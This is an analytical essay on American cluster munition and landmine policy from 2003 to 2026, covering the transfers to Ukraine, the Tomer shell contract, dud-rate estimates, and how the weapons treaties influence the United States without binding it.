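American and British forces used far more cluster munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly 13,000 containing 1.8 to 2 million submunitions, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. The submunitions numbered about a tenth of the 20 million that American, British and French forces dropped on Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. The weapons used in 2003 included ATACMS, a ballistic missile whose early version scatters 950 M74 submunitions. Unexploded M74s "littered farmland" afterwards, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munition Transfers Raise Humanitarian Concerns*.

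The last known American use of cluster munitions was a single strike in Yemen in December 2009. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor attributes it to the United States and notes that neither the American nor the Yemeni government has publicly denied this. The strike came a year and a half after the Pentagon adopted its 2008 policy but did not breach that policy's deadline, which was still nine years away.

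In 2016 the Air Force said it had dropped no cluster munitions in its campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq, Libya and Syria. But a coalition led by Saudi Arabia used American-made cluster munitions in Yemen between 2015 and 2017, with American logistical support. Obama suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia in May 2016, after reports that the coalition had used them in civilian areas.

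### The one percent rule of 2008

In 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen set the Pentagon's first limit on cluster munitions, ordering that submunitions made from 2005 onward fail less than one percent of the time. The order did not cover munitions already in storage, which were the larger problem. In 2004 the Pentagon told Congress that it had 5.5 million cluster munitions containing about 728.5 million submunitions, and that total apparently left out stocks in other countries.

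Robert Gates, defense secretary under George W. Bush, applied the standard to the existing stockpile. He signed his policy on June 19, 2008, three weeks after governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. The policy gave the military until the end of 2018 to stop using any cluster munition that leaves more than one percent of its submunitions unexploded. The Obama administration reaffirmed it in 2011.

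Almost none of the stockpile met this standard. In 2011 the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales said that the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an air-dropped bomb with ten submunitions, was the only American cluster munition with a compliant submunition. The 2004 inventory listed 3,099 of these bombs, or about one in every 1,800 cluster munitions. To meet the deadline, the military would have had to replace or give up nearly all the others.

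The Pentagon never carried out the policy, according to *The Use of Cluster Munitions* (Pomper 2022). Stephen Pomper, who worked on the issue in Obama's White House, finds the reasons "murky". He points out that Gates set no interim targets for shrinking the stockpile and did not require public progress reports. He also suspects that Obama's 2014 limits on landmines made defense officials more attached to cluster munitions, which can also slow an advancing army. Finally, he suggests that the Pentagon may not have been fully committed to its own policy in the first place.

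The United States military removed surplus cluster munitions from its active inventory by June 2009. But in March 2019, three months after the original deadline, only about 94,000 tons of the cluster munitions in the United States were in the account for weapons awaiting disposal, while about 203,000 tons were still outside it.

### The 2017 policy

On November 30, 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced Gates's policy. He called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility". The Pentagon still planned to replace the ones that missed the one percent standard, but Shanahan set no date for finishing. Until the replacement was complete, combatant commanders could approve their use to "meet immediate warfighting demand".

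Shanahan also loosened the standard for new purchases. Since 2017 the Pentagon has been able to buy a cluster munition that passes any one of three tests:

- No more than one percent of its submunitions fail to detonate.
- Each submunition has a set of safety features, which include an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an internal power source without which it cannot explode.
- The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not prohibit it.

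A munition with the right safety features can therefore qualify even if more than one percent of its submunitions fail.

American forces are not known to have used cluster munitions since the change, so it had no visible effect on their conduct. But it kept old artillery shells available, and in 2023 the Biden administration began sending such shells to Ukraine.

### The transfers to Ukraine

Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American ambassador to the United Nations, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that cluster munitions had "no place on the battlefield". The administration quickly added a footnote to the official transcript narrowing her remark to munitions "directed against civilians", since the United States considers the weapon lawful in itself.

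Ukraine began asking publicly for cluster munitions in early 2023. On July 7, Biden approved the first transfer, setting aside the export moratorium. The administration made at least seven transfers by October 2024 but did not disclose the quantities. It sent 155mm artillery shells in July and September 2023 and ATACMS missiles that October. It announced more shells in March 2024.

Officials justified the first shipment by saying the shells would be "useful especially against dug-in Russian positions", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose ‘severe, foreseeable dangers’*. Ukraine was also short of artillery ammunition, particularly by March 2024, when Congress was delaying further military aid. A cluster shell covers more ground than an ordinary one, which gives an army with few shells another reason to want them.

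An American official said that, in return, Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the shells in urban areas where civilians live and to record where it used them. The agreement is classified, so outsiders cannot check Ukraine's conduct against its terms.

#### The disputed dud rate

The Pentagon said that fewer than 2.35 percent of the submunitions in the artillery shells would fail, but it classified the test data behind that figure. Even if the figure is correct, it is more than twice the rate Gates had been willing to accept after 2018.

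The Monitor inferred from briefings to Congress that the shells were of two types, the M864 with 72 submunitions and the M483A1 with 88. Both carry M42 and M46 submunitions, which have historically had a failure rate of 6 to 14 percent. An M864 leaves an average of 1.7 duds at a failure rate of 2.35 percent and ten at 14 percent.

Human Rights Watch puts the failure rate at "at least 14 percent", treating the top of the Monitor's range as a minimum. That goes further than the historical data, although soft ground, wind and dense vegetation can all raise the rate in the field. The Pentagon may have selected its most reliable batches for Ukraine, which could put the rate below the historical range, but it asked the public to accept that lower rate without evidence. The submunitions in the ATACMS missiles are thought to fail 5 to 10 percent of the time or more, so each missile could leave roughly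 50 to 95 duds.

#### How allies reacted

Within two days of the announcement, leaders of 19 countries had expressed concern. Nine were NATO allies, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany. More than two dozen governments eventually criticized the decision. In September 2023 the members of the cluster convention jointly condemned "any use of cluster munitions by any actor", but the transfers continued for another year.

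Germany was more directly involved because American cluster munitions passed through its territory on their way to Ukraine. In *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*, Basmaci and Chappell argue that Germany violated the convention by allowing this. The convention does not mention transit, so their argument depends on how broadly one reads its bans on transfer and assistance.

#### What the munitions did in Ukraine

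Ukrainian forces fired the American munitions at the front, but there is no public measure of how well they worked or how many civilians they harmed. Casualty records do not separate them from the other cluster munitions used in the war. Russia had used cluster munitions repeatedly from the start of the invasion, and killed at least 58 civilians with one missile at Kramatorsk railway station in April 2022. The United Nations and Human Rights Watch found that Ukraine had also used them around Izium in 2022, before any American ones arrived, though Ukraine denied it.

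Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 927 people in Ukraine in 2025, the highest total of any country for the fourth year running. Most cluster munition casualties recorded worldwide that year came from attacks rather than from duds. The harm from duds will take longer to appear, and clearance teams will have trouble estimating it while the United States keeps the quantities and types secret.

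### The Tomer contract

On September 30, 2025, the Pentagon signed a contract with Tomer, an arms company owned by the Israeli government, for a new 155mm cluster shell called the XM1208. The public learned of it in February 2026 from The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). The Pentagon awarded the contract without competition, using a "public interest" exception that Congress had recently made easier to apply to deals involving Israel, Taiwan and Ukraine.

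The Intercept found the deal in a federal database and valued it at $210 million over three years. Basmaci and Chappell give $829.1 million, which they describe as the ceiling of an indefinite-quantity contract. Such a contract commits the government to a minimum purchase and lets it order more, up to the ceiling. The most likely explanation is that $210 million is the amount committed or planned so far, while $829.1 million is the most the Pentagon could spend without a new contract. Neither article gives a breakdown that would confirm this. By either figure, the deal is the Pentagon's largest recorded purchase of weapons from an Israeli company. It is also large for Tomer, which had sales of $173 million the previous year.

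#### The shell and its history

The XM1208 is the American version of the M999, a shell that the Israeli company IMI Systems developed after Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 drew wide criticism. The American military began testing it in 2017. Elbit Systems, a private Israeli company, bought IMI in 2018 and cancelled the shell after investors from countries in the cluster convention objected. Israel had meanwhile set up Tomer, which had no such restriction, and the US Army adopted the design. An Army publication from 2024 lists Elbit as a production partner, despite the company's pledge not to make cluster munitions.

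Each shell releases nine submunitions, which burst in the air and throw out about 1,200 tungsten fragments apiece. The shell meets one of the five conditions for an exemption from the convention because it has fewer than ten submunitions. But the exemption also requires each submunition to find and engage a single target, and these are built to hit whatever is in the area. In its notice to potential manufacturers, the Army says the shell will engage "imprecisely located enemies within an area".

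The Army designed the shell for a dud rate below one percent. An Army spokesman said it had passed all required tests and complied with the Pentagon's cluster munition policy. But since 2017 a munition has been able to comply through its safety features alone, so his statement does not establish the dud rate. No combat data is public, although photographs published by The Guardian in 2025 suggest that Israel had fired the M999 in Lebanon.

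An earlier Israeli submunition, the M85, gives reason for caution. It also had a self-destruct mechanism, and its manufacturer advertised a hazardous dud rate below 0.1 percent. After the 2006 war, researchers from the charity Norwegian People's Aid studied M85 strikes and found that about 10 percent of the submunitions had failed to explode.

Even with a 10 percent failure rate, however, the XM1208 would leave only about one dud per shell, because it carries so few submunitions. An old M864 shell leaves four to ten at its historical failure rates. A campaigner for Humanity & Inclusion told The Intercept that the new shell would leave large numbers of lethal duds even if it met the one percent target. At that rate, it would take about 11 shells to leave one dud, so an army would have to fire a great many shells to leave large numbers. The stronger objection is that, during the attack itself,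 each shell scatters more than 10,000 fragments over a place where the Army may not know exactly where the enemy is.

#### Buying abroad and making at home

The Tomer deal revived cluster munition production in Israel but not in the United States. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons. The Pentagon last budgeted money for making new cluster munitions in 2007, and American companies kept making them for foreign customers until 2016.

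The Army does want an American source. On December 5, 2025, it published a market survey asking which companies could make 30,000 XM1208 shells a year in the United States. Responsible Statecraft describes the survey as a request for bids, but Basmaci and Chappell quote its purpose as "to identify potential sources within the United States". Such a survey lets the Army find out who could do the work before it decides whether to offer a contract.

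Cluster Munition Monitor 2026, the campaigners' annual report, found no evidence of new American development or production of cluster munitions, but it did find signs that the United States plans to produce them again, according to Handicap International's German-language summary, *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). The summary also reports that in December 2025 the United States voted against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the cluster convention, after abstaining every year since 2015. Russia was the only other country to vote against it.

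### Unverified reports from Iran

American forces may have used cluster munitions in the 2026 war against Iran, which would be their first known use since 2009. Cluster Munition Monitor 2026 mentions reports of use in Iran by Israel, the United States or both, but its researchers could not verify them. Mine Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) lists the United States only as a possible user. Iran's repeated use of cluster munitions against Israel in the same war is confirmed.

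The Gator mines found near Shiraz do not settle the question, because they count as mines rather than cluster munitions.

### Türkiye's request

Türkiye holds cluster munitions that it made in part under American licences dating from 1987, and it needs American consent to pass them on. On August 3, 2026, the State Department notified Congress of a Turkish request to transfer a large quantity of them to Ukraine, and said it was prepared to agree. The deal is worth $256 million and includes 12 rocket launchers. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the munitions:

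| Munition | Number | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M39 ATACMS missiles | 70 | 950 | 66,500 |
| M26 rockets | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 |
| M509A1 203mm artillery shells | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 |
| Total | 49,594 | | 10,151,956 |

This is at least five times as many submunitions as American and British forces used in Iraq in 2003. The United States retired the artillery shells in 1994, along with the howitzers that fired them. Ukraine has guns of that calibre, and the State Department told Congress that Ukraine already has similar munitions. Türkiye wants to clear out old stock and spend its money on newer equipment.

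Tyshchenko (2026), in *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye*, explains that under American law, consent to the sale would take effect after 15 days unless both houses of Congress, then in recess, passed a resolution against it. The period ended without formal opposition. It is not publicly known whether President Trump made a special determination to get around the export moratorium, as Biden had done.

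Tyshchenko's headline was premature. Nazli (2026), in *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, reports that Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said in late August, after the 15 days were over, that negotiations were continuing. On September 8, Human Rights Watch still described the transfer as a plan. These reports, the latest on the deal, mention neither a delivery nor a cancellation.

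Two obstacles could explain the delay. Russia protested to Washington and Ankara on August 15 and warned that the transfer would seriously harm relations. The plan also relies on private companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria, and Bulgaria is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The deal might have stayed secret if Türkiye had split it into smaller shipments. Nazli cites a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet that governments often divide sensitive shipments into batches too small to require notice to Congress, with Washington's tacit approval. If so, the public record may understate how many American-designed cluster munitions have reached Ukraine through other countries.

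### How many duds would the Turkish munitions leave?

If Ukraine received and fired all 10,151,956 submunitions in the package, a dud rate of one percent would leave about 101,500 unexploded.

| Dud rate | Where the rate comes from | Duds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Limit in the export moratorium and in Gates's policy | About 101,500 |
| 2.5 percent | Slightly above the Pentagon's claim for the shells sent in 2023 | About 253,800 |
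| 6 percent | Lowest historical rate for M42 and M46 submunitions, from the Monitor | About 609,100 |
| 14 percent | Highest historical rate for M42 and M46 submunitions, from the Monitor | About 1,421,300 |

The last two rows are the most realistic because the artillery shells are more than 30 years old and hold M42 submunitions, which make up 83 percent of the total. The Pentagon's 2.35 percent claim was about other shells from its own stocks. However, the calculation also applies the M42 and M46 rates to the rockets and missiles, which carry different submunitions. For the artillery shells alone, the range is about 507,600 to 1,184,400 duds.

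Aris (2026), in *Russia demands answers from US, Turkey over cluster bombs for Ukraine*, gives a much higher failure rate for the submunitions, about 40 percent, and credits Human Rights Watch, but the group's statement on the deal gives no rate. The number may come from Lebanon. Responsible Statecraft says the United Nations found that roughly 40 percent of American-made submunitions failed there in 2006. That is well above the 25 percent implied by the first United Nations estimate of duds from that war, and deminers later halved that estimate.

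Clearance teams across all member states of the cluster convention destroyed 64,898 leftover submunitions in 2025. At that pace, clearing the duds from the Turkish package would take about a year and a half if one percent of its submunitions failed, and almost 22 years if 14 percent did.

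## How can a treaty influence a state that never joined it?

Neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions legally binds the United States, but both have affected its conduct. Campaigners have pressed American officials to act on their own statements. Allies that joined the treaties have asked American forces to keep the weapons out of their territory. Senators and retired officers have pushed for similar limits in Washington, and investors have made the weapons a poor business. This pressure had its clearest effect on antipersonnel mines between 1996 and 2014, but it did not stop the transfers to Ukraine or the Hegseth order of December 2025.

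### The boomerang pattern and the norm life cycle

Political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described one way such pressure builds, the boomerang pattern, in their 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders*. Campaigners who fail to persuade their own government recruit allies abroad, who then press that government from outside. Keck and Sikkink were thinking mostly of repressive states, where people had few ways to complain at home. American mine campaigners had plenty of access in Washington but still lost there in May 1996, when Clinton kept most of the mines. Five months later, Canada offered them a treaty that Washington could not block.

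The same year, Sikkink and Martha Finnemore described the "norm life cycle", the stages by which a standard of behaviour spreads among governments. At first a few committed people have to persuade each government on the merits. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the standard, others follow quickly, in a "cascade", partly because they do not want to be among the last to accept it. Eventually governments take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Landmines were one of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

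In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) describes how both weapons bans spread quickly despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. Bower (2015) argues in *Norms without the great powers* that a treaty creates social expectations that affect non-members as well as members. On this view, the Mine Ban Treaty changed American behaviour even though no powerful state enforced it.

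The United States never reached the last stage of the cycle, in which a government takes a norm for granted. It has repeatedly reopened the question of landmines when the presidency changed hands, which a government at that stage would not do.

### Rhetorical entrapment

Rhetorical entrapment means pressing a government to act on its own stated principles until abandoning them would be damaging. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower (2020) traces 25 years of American policy and uses this idea to explain why Obama adopted most of the mine ban in 2014 despite long-standing military and political opposition.

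The influence began with campaigners and their political allies, who made claims about how many civilians landmines killed and what a decent government should do. American officials replied that their mines were safer than others, but to make that defense they had to accept that harm to civilians was the right test of a mine. Clinton conceded much of this in 1994 when he called for landmines to be eventually eliminated. So did Bush in his 2004 policy, which rejected the treaty but gave up long-lived mines because of the harm they cause.

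The Pentagon then had a reason to look for substitutes. It has spent more than $2 billion since the late 1990s on technologies that could replace antipersonnel mines, according to *Undermining Norms*, a 2021 Just Security article by Bower and a co-author. Before 2020, every system in development needed a soldier to set it off, so the Pentagon was designing weapons to comply with the mine ban even though the United States had refused to sign it.

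US policy tightened only after military practice had changed. As training, purchasing plans and substitutes for antipersonnel mines changed, the mines mattered less to military planners and became easier for a president to restrict. Bower and his co-author describe the 2014 limits as largely putting in writing what American forces were already doing.

The influence of public pressure is clearest in two reviews of US landmine policy. In 2009 the Obama administration finished a first review and kept Bush's rules. After an outcry it promised a fuller review, which produced the 2014 policy. In April 2021 the Pentagon indicated that Biden would keep Trump's rules, which he had promised during his campaign to reverse. After another backlash, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the ambassador to the United Nations, soon announced a formal review. Biden restored the earlier limits the next year.

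Opponents of the treaty agree that it influenced both presidents. According to a critical Heritage Foundation paper (2022), Obama and Biden acted with the "avowed desire" of bringing the United States into line with the treaty, against the advice of the military. If the military did object, that weakens one part of Bower's account, because a military that no longer relied on these mines would have had little reason to do so.

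Bower's account has other difficulties. Officials can refuse to argue on the campaigners' terms. When Representative James McGovern asked about the treaty in July 2001, the State Department replied that the United States "bears unique security burdens" and could not undercut its military, according to the Arms Control Association. A government that claims a special role in the world is harder to fault by comparing it with other governments. Bower also predicted that the Trump administration would keep Obama's limits because the mines had become so marginal, but he acknowledged in 2021 that the new policy looked like a substantial reversal. The order of events he describes would also look much the same if the Pentagon had lost interest in the mines for purely military reasons.

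### Turning the law of war against its authors

The law of war already tells armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and not to attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. Armies say they follow these rules. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that campaigners accepted these rules as stated and compared them with what the weapons did. Philosophers call this "immanent critique", which means judging a practice by its own declared standards. Campaigners therefore did not need to persuade American officials to accept pacifism or any new moral principle.

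Before the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, military commanders and arms control diplomats largely settled among themselves whether a weapon was lawful and useful. Few outsiders could dispute a commander's claims. Field surveys changed this by counting the unexploded submunitions left after a war, which let journalists check a manufacturer's claimed dud rate. In Lebanon, surveys of the Israeli M85 found about a hundred times the advertised rate of hazardous duds.

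Petrova concludes that the treaties restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy. She rejects both the view that governments ban only useless weapons and the criticism that humanitarian treaties mainly make the remaining ways of waging war look respectable. That criticism still has some force here, because if cluster munitions are judged by their dud rate, a government can answer objections by promising a better fuse.

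When the Biden administration sent Ukraine cluster shells and landmines, it accepted the campaigners' test of whether a weapon endangers civilians and said that these weapons passed. It stressed the low dud rate it claimed for the shells and the short life of the mines, and it obtained promises that Ukraine would keep both out of populated areas. Having to argue on the campaigners' terms may well have shaped the conditions on these transfers, but it did not prevent them.

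### The ambassador's edited speech

On March 2, 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, US ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield told the United Nations General Assembly that Russia was moving "exceptionally lethal weaponry" into Ukraine "which has no place on the battlefield". She named cluster munitions and vacuum bombs, which she said "are banned under the Geneva Convention" (The Hill, *US ambassador to UN offers condemnation of Russian actions*). This was legally incorrect, because the Geneva Conventions ban attacks on civilians but do not ban either weapon as such.

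Within hours of the US ambassador to the UN condemning Russia's use of cluster bombs, the American mission edited the transcript to limit her condemnation to attacks on civilians, Democracy Now! reported in *US Amends UN Ambassador's Condemnation of Russia's Use of Cluster Bombs*. Responsible Statecraft (2022) published an image of the edited text and argued that her original statement was right. The full speech stayed online, so Schram was able to compare the two versions in a newspaper column, *Messaging dud on cluster bombs*, after Biden approved the first shipment of cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023.

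The speed of the correction suggests that officials expected the original sentence to cause trouble, since the United States could not easily keep or give away weapons that it had said had no place on any battlefield. But a few hours of editing restored the government's legal position, and Biden decided to send the weapons 16 months later despite the remark, though he called it "a very difficult decision".

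The mission was also protecting an older position. In October 2019 the United States had said it did not accept that the cluster convention "represents an emerging norm", according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. When most states follow a rule out of a sense of obligation, it can become customary law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty. A state can stay exempt through such denials if it makes them consistently while the rule is forming. An ambassador who condemns the weapon outright makes the objection look less consistent.

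### Admiral Cooper's condemnation of Iran

Four years later an American commander said something similar, and nobody corrected him. In a video on March 16, 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv and called cluster munitions an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". *Admiral's Comments Undercut Pentagon's Cluster Munition Policy* (Ismay, 2026), a New York Times story, contrasted this with the Pentagon's 2017 position that the weapons are legitimate. The Pentagon was also buying a new cluster shell from Tomer at the time.

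*New York Times Launches Unfounded Hypocrisy Charge at CENTCOM's Admiral Cooper* (2026), an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, defends Cooper against the charge of hypocrisy. His best defense is that he was condemning an attack on a city, since he also spoke of "civilian neighborhoods". But his word "inherently" describes the weapon itself, wherever an army fires it. The law of war prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the United States accepts that rule. Taken literally, his statement means that the shells in American depots are illegal.

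Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) acknowledged that Cooper's remarks might reflect a change in how the military sees cluster munitions. No such change has followed. In August the State Department said it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine more than ten million submunitions. Central Command did not retract or explain the remarks. Ismay offered Cooper an interview to clarify them, but a member of Cooper's staff refused.

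Cooper has since written, in a May 26 memo to his forces, that "protecting civilian life" was a key part of their job and that the law of armed conflict was "not a constraint on our lethality", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Campaigners could also use this statement to criticize the Pentagon by its own standards, but it is unclear whether that would do the Pentagon any harm. The government took the trouble to remove the contradiction in 2022, but in 2026 it left it in place and suffered little beyond some critical coverage.

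### Glanville's objection

Rhetorical entrapment works only if a government cares about being caught contradicting itself. Glanville (2019), in *The limits of rhetorical entrapment in a post-truth age*, argues that it will be of limited use against leaders who can deflect criticism with post-truth tactics. A leader who denies the facts, changes the subject or shrugs off the charge is not harmed by the inconsistency. Glanville adds that shaming had problems even before such leaders, because a government that complies to escape embarrassment may resume its old conduct once attention moves elsewhere. He suggests presenting compliance as an opportunity, and admits that this is hard to do.

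Petrova's work on "naming and praising" suggests that campaigners already do some of this. Praise is probably more useful for persuading governments that are leaning towards a ban to join it than for restraining one that sees the ban as a threat to its army.

Bower and his co-author offer the best reply to Glanville. They studied what happened after Trump lifted Obama's limits on antipersonnel mines in January 2020. When they wrote in 2021, American forces had used no such mines under the new policy, and the Pentagon had neither bought any nor budgeted money for them for fiscal year 2021. The policy still reserved the mines for "exceptional circumstances" and said they would "not be a default option". Early shaming had changed training, purchasing and war plans, and those changes remained when a president less sensitive to shaming took office.

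The administration also kept its review secret and waited until 2020 to announce a policy based on work it had finished in 2018. At most, this suggests that officials expected an outcry and wanted to avoid it, since defense reviews are often secret and slow.

Events since 2021 have weakened this reply. Bower and his co-author relied on little more than a year of non-use, during which American forces fought no war that called for mines. They noted that the United States had transferred no antipersonnel mines since 1992, and that Trump's policy had not led other countries to backslide. The United States has since sent such mines to Ukraine, and five European countries have left the treaty. The remaining argument is that entrapment leaves practical obstacles. The United States has not produced these mines recently, and the batteries in its existing stock are running down. A president who feels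 no shame can order new mines, but carrying out the order takes money and time, and a successor may cancel it.

Glanville may also put too much weight on post-truth politics. Biden's government cared about its reputation and still sent the mines, calling them a "limited exception" to its own policy, as Abramson reports. Campaigners tried entrapment on Estonia too. In Inkstick's *Withdrawing from Mine Ban Treaty Would Be a Self-Inflicted Strategic Defeat*, they quoted Estonia's statement to the United Nations a year earlier in support of "global efforts to strengthen international law", but Estonia still left the treaty. Neither government denied the facts, and both openly said that the war with Russia mattered more.

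Inconsistency still weakens a government's criticism of others. *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), from the American defense research organisation CNA, notes that Russia may have helped to litter nearly a third of Ukraine with mines, and asks what the United States can say about it from outside the treaty. The question became more awkward in November 2024, when the United States sent its own mines to Ukraine.

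### What allies can refuse

Allies have a more practical kind of leverage. The treaties forbid members to assist in banned activities, so a member that hosts American forces or fights beside them has a legal reason to object to the weapons. American planners must then move the weapons, find a legal way around the objection or do without them.

The United States removed weapons from some allied countries that had joined the bans. Norway required it to take its antipersonnel mines out of the country before Norway's own stockpile deadline in 2003, and American mines also left Italy and Spain, according to the Monitor's reports. American cluster munitions left Norway and Britain in 2010. Germany and Japan, however, maintained that mines on American bases were outside their jurisdiction or control and therefore not covered by their treaty duties. The removals did not require the United States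 to destroy any weapons, and it could store them elsewhere.

Joint operations caused more trouble during the cluster munition talks. The United States stayed away from the negotiations but pressed its allies to ensure the treaty would not stop them from fighting alongside American troops. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, covers the dispute in its chapter "Crunch point". The dispute led to Article 21, which lets members take part in military operations with states that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munitions.

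Article 21 also requires members to tell their allies about their obligations and to make their "best efforts to discourage" any use of cluster munitions. So the United States helped to shape a treaty whose negotiation it had refused to join, and in return its allies had to try to discourage it from using the weapon. The concession removed what would have been the strongest form of pressure, an ally's refusal to fight alongside American forces that used cluster munitions.

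In 2023, American cluster munitions reached Ukraine through Germany and Poland. Poland had never joined the cluster convention, but Germany had joined and had criticised the transfer. The German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention as foreign minister in 2008, said that Germany was right to oppose the weapons but should not block the United States in the circumstances. An ally that depends on American protection and wants the recipient of the weapons to win is unlikely to close its roads and depots over a disputed reading of a treaty.

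Mines drew similar complaints. When Trump relaxed the rules in 2020, the European Union said within days that the use of antipersonnel mines "anywhere, anytime, and by any actor remains completely unacceptable". The Arms Control Association called this a rare rebuke. *Trump expansion of U.S. land mine use may cause more civilian casualties* (2020), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that the policy would hamper military cooperation with treaty members. The warning was reasonable, but nobody could test it because American forces did not then lay any mines beside their allies.

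This pressure was always weak in Korea. South Korea, the ally with the most at stake in the American mine exception, belongs to neither treaty, so it had no legal reason to oppose the exception.

### The European withdrawals

In 2020 every NATO member except the United States belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty. To lay antipersonnel mines on another member's territory, US forces would have needed the cooperation of a government that had promised never to assist. Five of those governments have since withdrawn from the treaty. The defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in a joint statement in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five gave formal notice between June 27 and August 20. The last six-month notice period ended in February 2026, which left six of NATO's 32 members outside the treaty.

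The location of the five countries matters more than their number, because all of them border Russia or its Kaliningrad exclave, and American forces in Europe would be most likely to want mines along this frontier. Lithuania was the only one of the five in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it left in March 2025. None of the five now has a treaty reason to object if American troops bring antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions to its territory. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to make antipersonnel mines, so they may encourage American use.

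Some allied pressure remains. Germany, Britain, Canada and most other NATO members are still in both treaties, and supplies for the alliance's eastern frontier would often have to cross their territory. But the European Union can no longer criticise American mine policy on behalf of governments that have all renounced the weapon, and American officials can answer allied objections by pointing out that some allies no longer share them.

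The remaining members reacted mildly to the withdrawals. At their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the departing states. The final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. Prince Mired of Jordan, the treaty's special envoy, warned that the treaty risked losing its "teeth". Hegseth signed his memo on the second day of the meeting.

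Five democracies left a humanitarian treaty, and the remaining members could do little more than express regret, because the treaty allows withdrawal. The United States then had less reason to fear what allies would say about its own change of policy. The withdrawals also complicate the norm life cycle, which has no stage for members that leave. The five were a small share of the 166 members, and most states still belong. But the five that left expected they might need the weapon, and such states are the best test of whether a government has really taken a norm for granted.

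### Leahy, the veterans and the generals

Foreign pressure has more effect when someone in Washington can turn it into law. For three decades that was mostly Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator from Vermont. He wrote the 1992 export moratorium, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty. In early 1996 Clinton signed another Leahy measure, a one-year moratorium on most American use of antipersonnel mines, which was due to begin in 1999 but never took effect.

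Chester (1999), in *Influence and Outcome*, a master's thesis by a US Army officer, describes the height of the campaign around Leahy. Bobby Muller's Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation led the interest groups. In March 1996 the press obtained a confidential letter that Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, had written after visiting Angola, urging Clinton to rethink the policy. Britain and Germany renounced antipersonnel mines. On April 3 the New York Times published an open letter, drafted by Muller's foundation, asking Clinton to lead the effort for a ban. By Chester's count, 14 retired generals signed it, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War.

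Civilians who oppose a weapon have trouble answering an officer who says that soldiers will die without it. The retired commanders behind the letter were better placed to answer, because they could say that they had fought wars and did not consider the mines essential. Yet six weeks later Clinton announced the policy that kept most of the mines.

Chester argues that such a strong campaign failed partly because the government officials who opposed a ban stayed united and had power over the decision that outsiders could not match. The election also mattered, because Clinton was vulnerable over his lack of military service and his opponent, Bob Dole, was a visibly wounded veteran of the Second World War. The campaigners mostly belonged to Clinton's political base and were unlikely to desert him over landmines, so disappointing them was less risky than offending the military.

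This is persuasive about the ban, but Chester goes too far in saying that the policy changed essentially nothing, because the campaign won the first American limits on use even though it did not get its main demand.

The campaign's support in Congress later grew. In 2010, 68 senators endorsed the idea of joining the treaty, one more than the 67 votes needed to ratify it when every senator is present. Obama never sent the treaty to the Senate, and some of the 68 might not have voted for it, since endorsing the idea is easier than voting for a treaty text. By 2021, Bower and his co-author thought such bipartisan agreement was impossible. That June, Leahy and Senator Jack Reed led a bipartisan letter asking Biden to restore Obama's limits, and Biden did so a year later.

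Leahy retired in January 2023, six months before Biden approved the first cluster munitions for Ukraine and nearly two years before Biden sent the mines. Leahy might not have been able to stop either transfer, since many of his usual allies wanted Ukraine to have whatever it asked for. But influence that depends on one senator's seniority and persistence ends with his career unless he has put it into law, as Leahy did with the export moratorium, which is still law.

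### Companies and their investors

A ban can also affect the companies that supply a state outside the treaty. Campaigners name the companies that make the weapon, and investors in treaty countries sell their shares, either because the law requires it or to protect their reputations. The companies also lose foreign buyers as more governments join the ban. When sales are small and the embarrassment is great, a company stops making the weapon.

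Campaigners first put pressure on manufacturers over mines. In 1997 Human Rights Watch published a list of 47 American companies that had been involved in making antipersonnel mines or their parts. Seventeen agreed to stop, including Motorola, which had not known that some of its components ended up in mines. Most of these firms sold parts with many other uses, so they gave up little by agreeing. Several large defense contractors refused.

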